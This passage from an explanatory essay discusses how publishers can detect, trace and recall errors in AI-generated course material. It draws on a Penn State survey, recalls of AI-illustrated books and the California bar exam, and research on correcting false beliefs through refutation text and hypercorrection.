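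With 200 learners, about 830 of the 960 correct questions will have at least one report, so a publisher that reviewed every reported question would have to review most of the bank. It could instead review only questions with ten or more reports. The wrong questions average 30 reports and the correct ones average two, so this rule would catch practically every error and flag almost no correct questions. But an error that only 1% of learners notice also averages two reports, so the publisher can't tell it from a correct question by the number of reports alone.

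A reviewer can conclusively check a report such as "x = −1 doesn't work" in a few seconds, whereas "This is confusing" could apply to anything. A report form should therefore ask what is wrong and how the learner knows, and a reviewer should read a detailed report even if no other learner has reported a problem.

Personalised material keeps N close to 1. Of the 20,000 errors in the earlier example of 2 million personalised items, learners would report about 3,000 and leave 17,000 unreported. At a false alarm rate of 1%, they would also report about 19,800 correct items. The company could recover some of the advantage of a shared course by grouping reports. If the 20,000 errors were variants of 100 underlying mistakes, each mistake would generate about 30 reports, each from a different person and worded differently. Someone would notice the pattern only if the company had recorded what the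 items had in common.

### Students' reports at Penn State

*Next-Gen Education* (2025) describes two computer science courses at Pennsylvania State University, among the few in which researchers asked students about errors in AI-written material. The researchers used GPT-4o to turn lecture recordings and slides into quizzes, flashcards, short lessons and practical scenarios. The courses had 650 students in total, and 360 of them answered a survey at the end of the semester.

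In each course, more than 35% of respondents said they had never come across incorrect information. Over 40% in discrete mathematics and over 50% in programming languages said they had come across it one to three times. A few reported eight or more errors. The instructors found fewer than ten inaccuracies in all the material, in a review described in the paper as "anecdotal". The researchers concluded that students had probably noticed the same few errors.

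They may be right, but the survey did not ask students to name the errors, so nobody could check whether students and instructors had found the same ones. Some students may have objected to correct statements, and others may have found errors that the instructors missed. The results would also be the same if the material contained another 50 errors that neither students nor instructors recognised.

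A report button beside each item would have produced much better data, because students would have reported errors while they could still see them. The researchers could then have used the overlap between students' and instructors' findings to estimate how many errors both groups had missed, as with two expert reviewers.

### Tracing an error and the people who saw it

Suppose a trainee nurse reports one of the 10,000 questions in her course, and an expert confirms that it gives an outdated dose. The publisher can fix that question in a minute, but then has to find out where the dose came from. If it came from one of the 1,000 source texts, the expert should read the other nine questions on that text, along with any lessons, hints and feedback that used it. Searching only for the number would miss items that give the dose in different units or use it in a calculation.

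An error can also come from the model rather than a source text. If a model multiplied an inequality by x without considering the sign of x, the publisher should search for every worked inequality that the same model wrote, whatever source text each was based on. Both searches depend on keeping every prompt and output, as Norman and Lacy recommend, and on linking each item to its source text.

The next step is to list the learners who saw any of the faulty items. Those who chose the outdated dose probably believed it. Those who chose the current dose also need to hear about the error, because they lost the mark and got feedback to change a right answer. If the error could injure a patient, the publisher should start with people already working on wards. It should also tell their teachers and employers, since some trainees will have left the course and stopped reading its messages.

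### Recalls so far

No published account of a recall of AI-written course material seems to report what happened to the learners. The closest recent case involves popular science books. In October 2026, a reader in China noticed a two-headed shrimp on the cover and an inside page of a book about South China Sea wildlife. The preface said AI had generated most of the illustrations. The publisher told online shops to stop selling the books and began recalling copies, according to Global Times' *‘Two-headed shrimp’ error in AI-generated illustrations prompts recall of marine life books* (2026).

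The two-headed shrimp and the map of "Venecky" in the Louisville school agenda were obvious errors, and in both cases the remedy was to remove the printed material. This was probably enough, because few readers will have believed the errors. It would not be enough for a wrong dose, because a reader may remember the dose after returning the book.

To correct its exam, the State Bar of California left 29 of the 200 questions out of candidates' scores. Of the 29 questions written with AI, six were among those left out. That protected the scores, but the audit does not report whether anyone told candidates which questions might have misstated the law.

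### Why a retraction is not enough

People often keep using a claim after learning that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the classic experiment, participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report suggests that somebody stored flammable liquids carelessly, and a later one corrects this. The researchers then ask questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and many participants still mention the liquids.

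According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction usually makes people rely on a false claim less, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that this can happen even when people demonstrably remember the correction. A student could therefore know that her course had withdrawn its definition of a p-value and still use the old definition when she reads about a drug trial.

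The effect varies with the task. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence from three experiments in which people formed an impression of a man and then read a retraction of something bad about him. All these experiments used invented stories that participants had only just read. A student may have practised a false rule for weeks, which could make it harder to dislodge. But she has a reason to want the right answer, and her course can give her practice in using it.

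One common explanation is that a bare retraction leaves people without a cause for the event. If they learn only that the liquids did not cause the fire, they keep relying on that cause because they have no other. A correction should therefore supply another cause. Researchers have tested both offering an alternative explanation and naming the false claim in the retraction, but *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* notes that earlier studies left it unclear how much each contributes.

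Science teachers use a similar method called refutation text, which states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains why. In classroom research, students who hold the misconception generally learn more from such a text than from one that gives only the correct account. A correction to the p-value lesson might read as follows:

> **Correction to lesson 4.** We wrongly told you that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the drug does not work. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the drug has no effect, so it does not measure how likely that assumption is to be true. If you concluded that fewer than 5% of "successful" drugs are useless, that was also wrong. In our example of 1,000 drugs, the figure was 36%.

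The last two sentences are there because correcting the definition alone would not undo that conclusion.

When people answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence and then see the right answers, they tend to correct their confident mistakes more often than their wrong guesses. Psychologists call this hypercorrection, and a likely reason is that people pay more attention when they are surprised. Students who are sure of a wrong answer are therefore not necessarily the hardest to correct, though the old answer may return over time.

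The surprise comes only if the learner finds out that she was wrong. A notice at the top of a course page is as easy to skip as the model answers were in the experiment with the faulty AI grader. The publisher could instead ask each affected learner the question about the 1,000 drugs, show the correction right after she answers, and ask a similar question a few weeks later.
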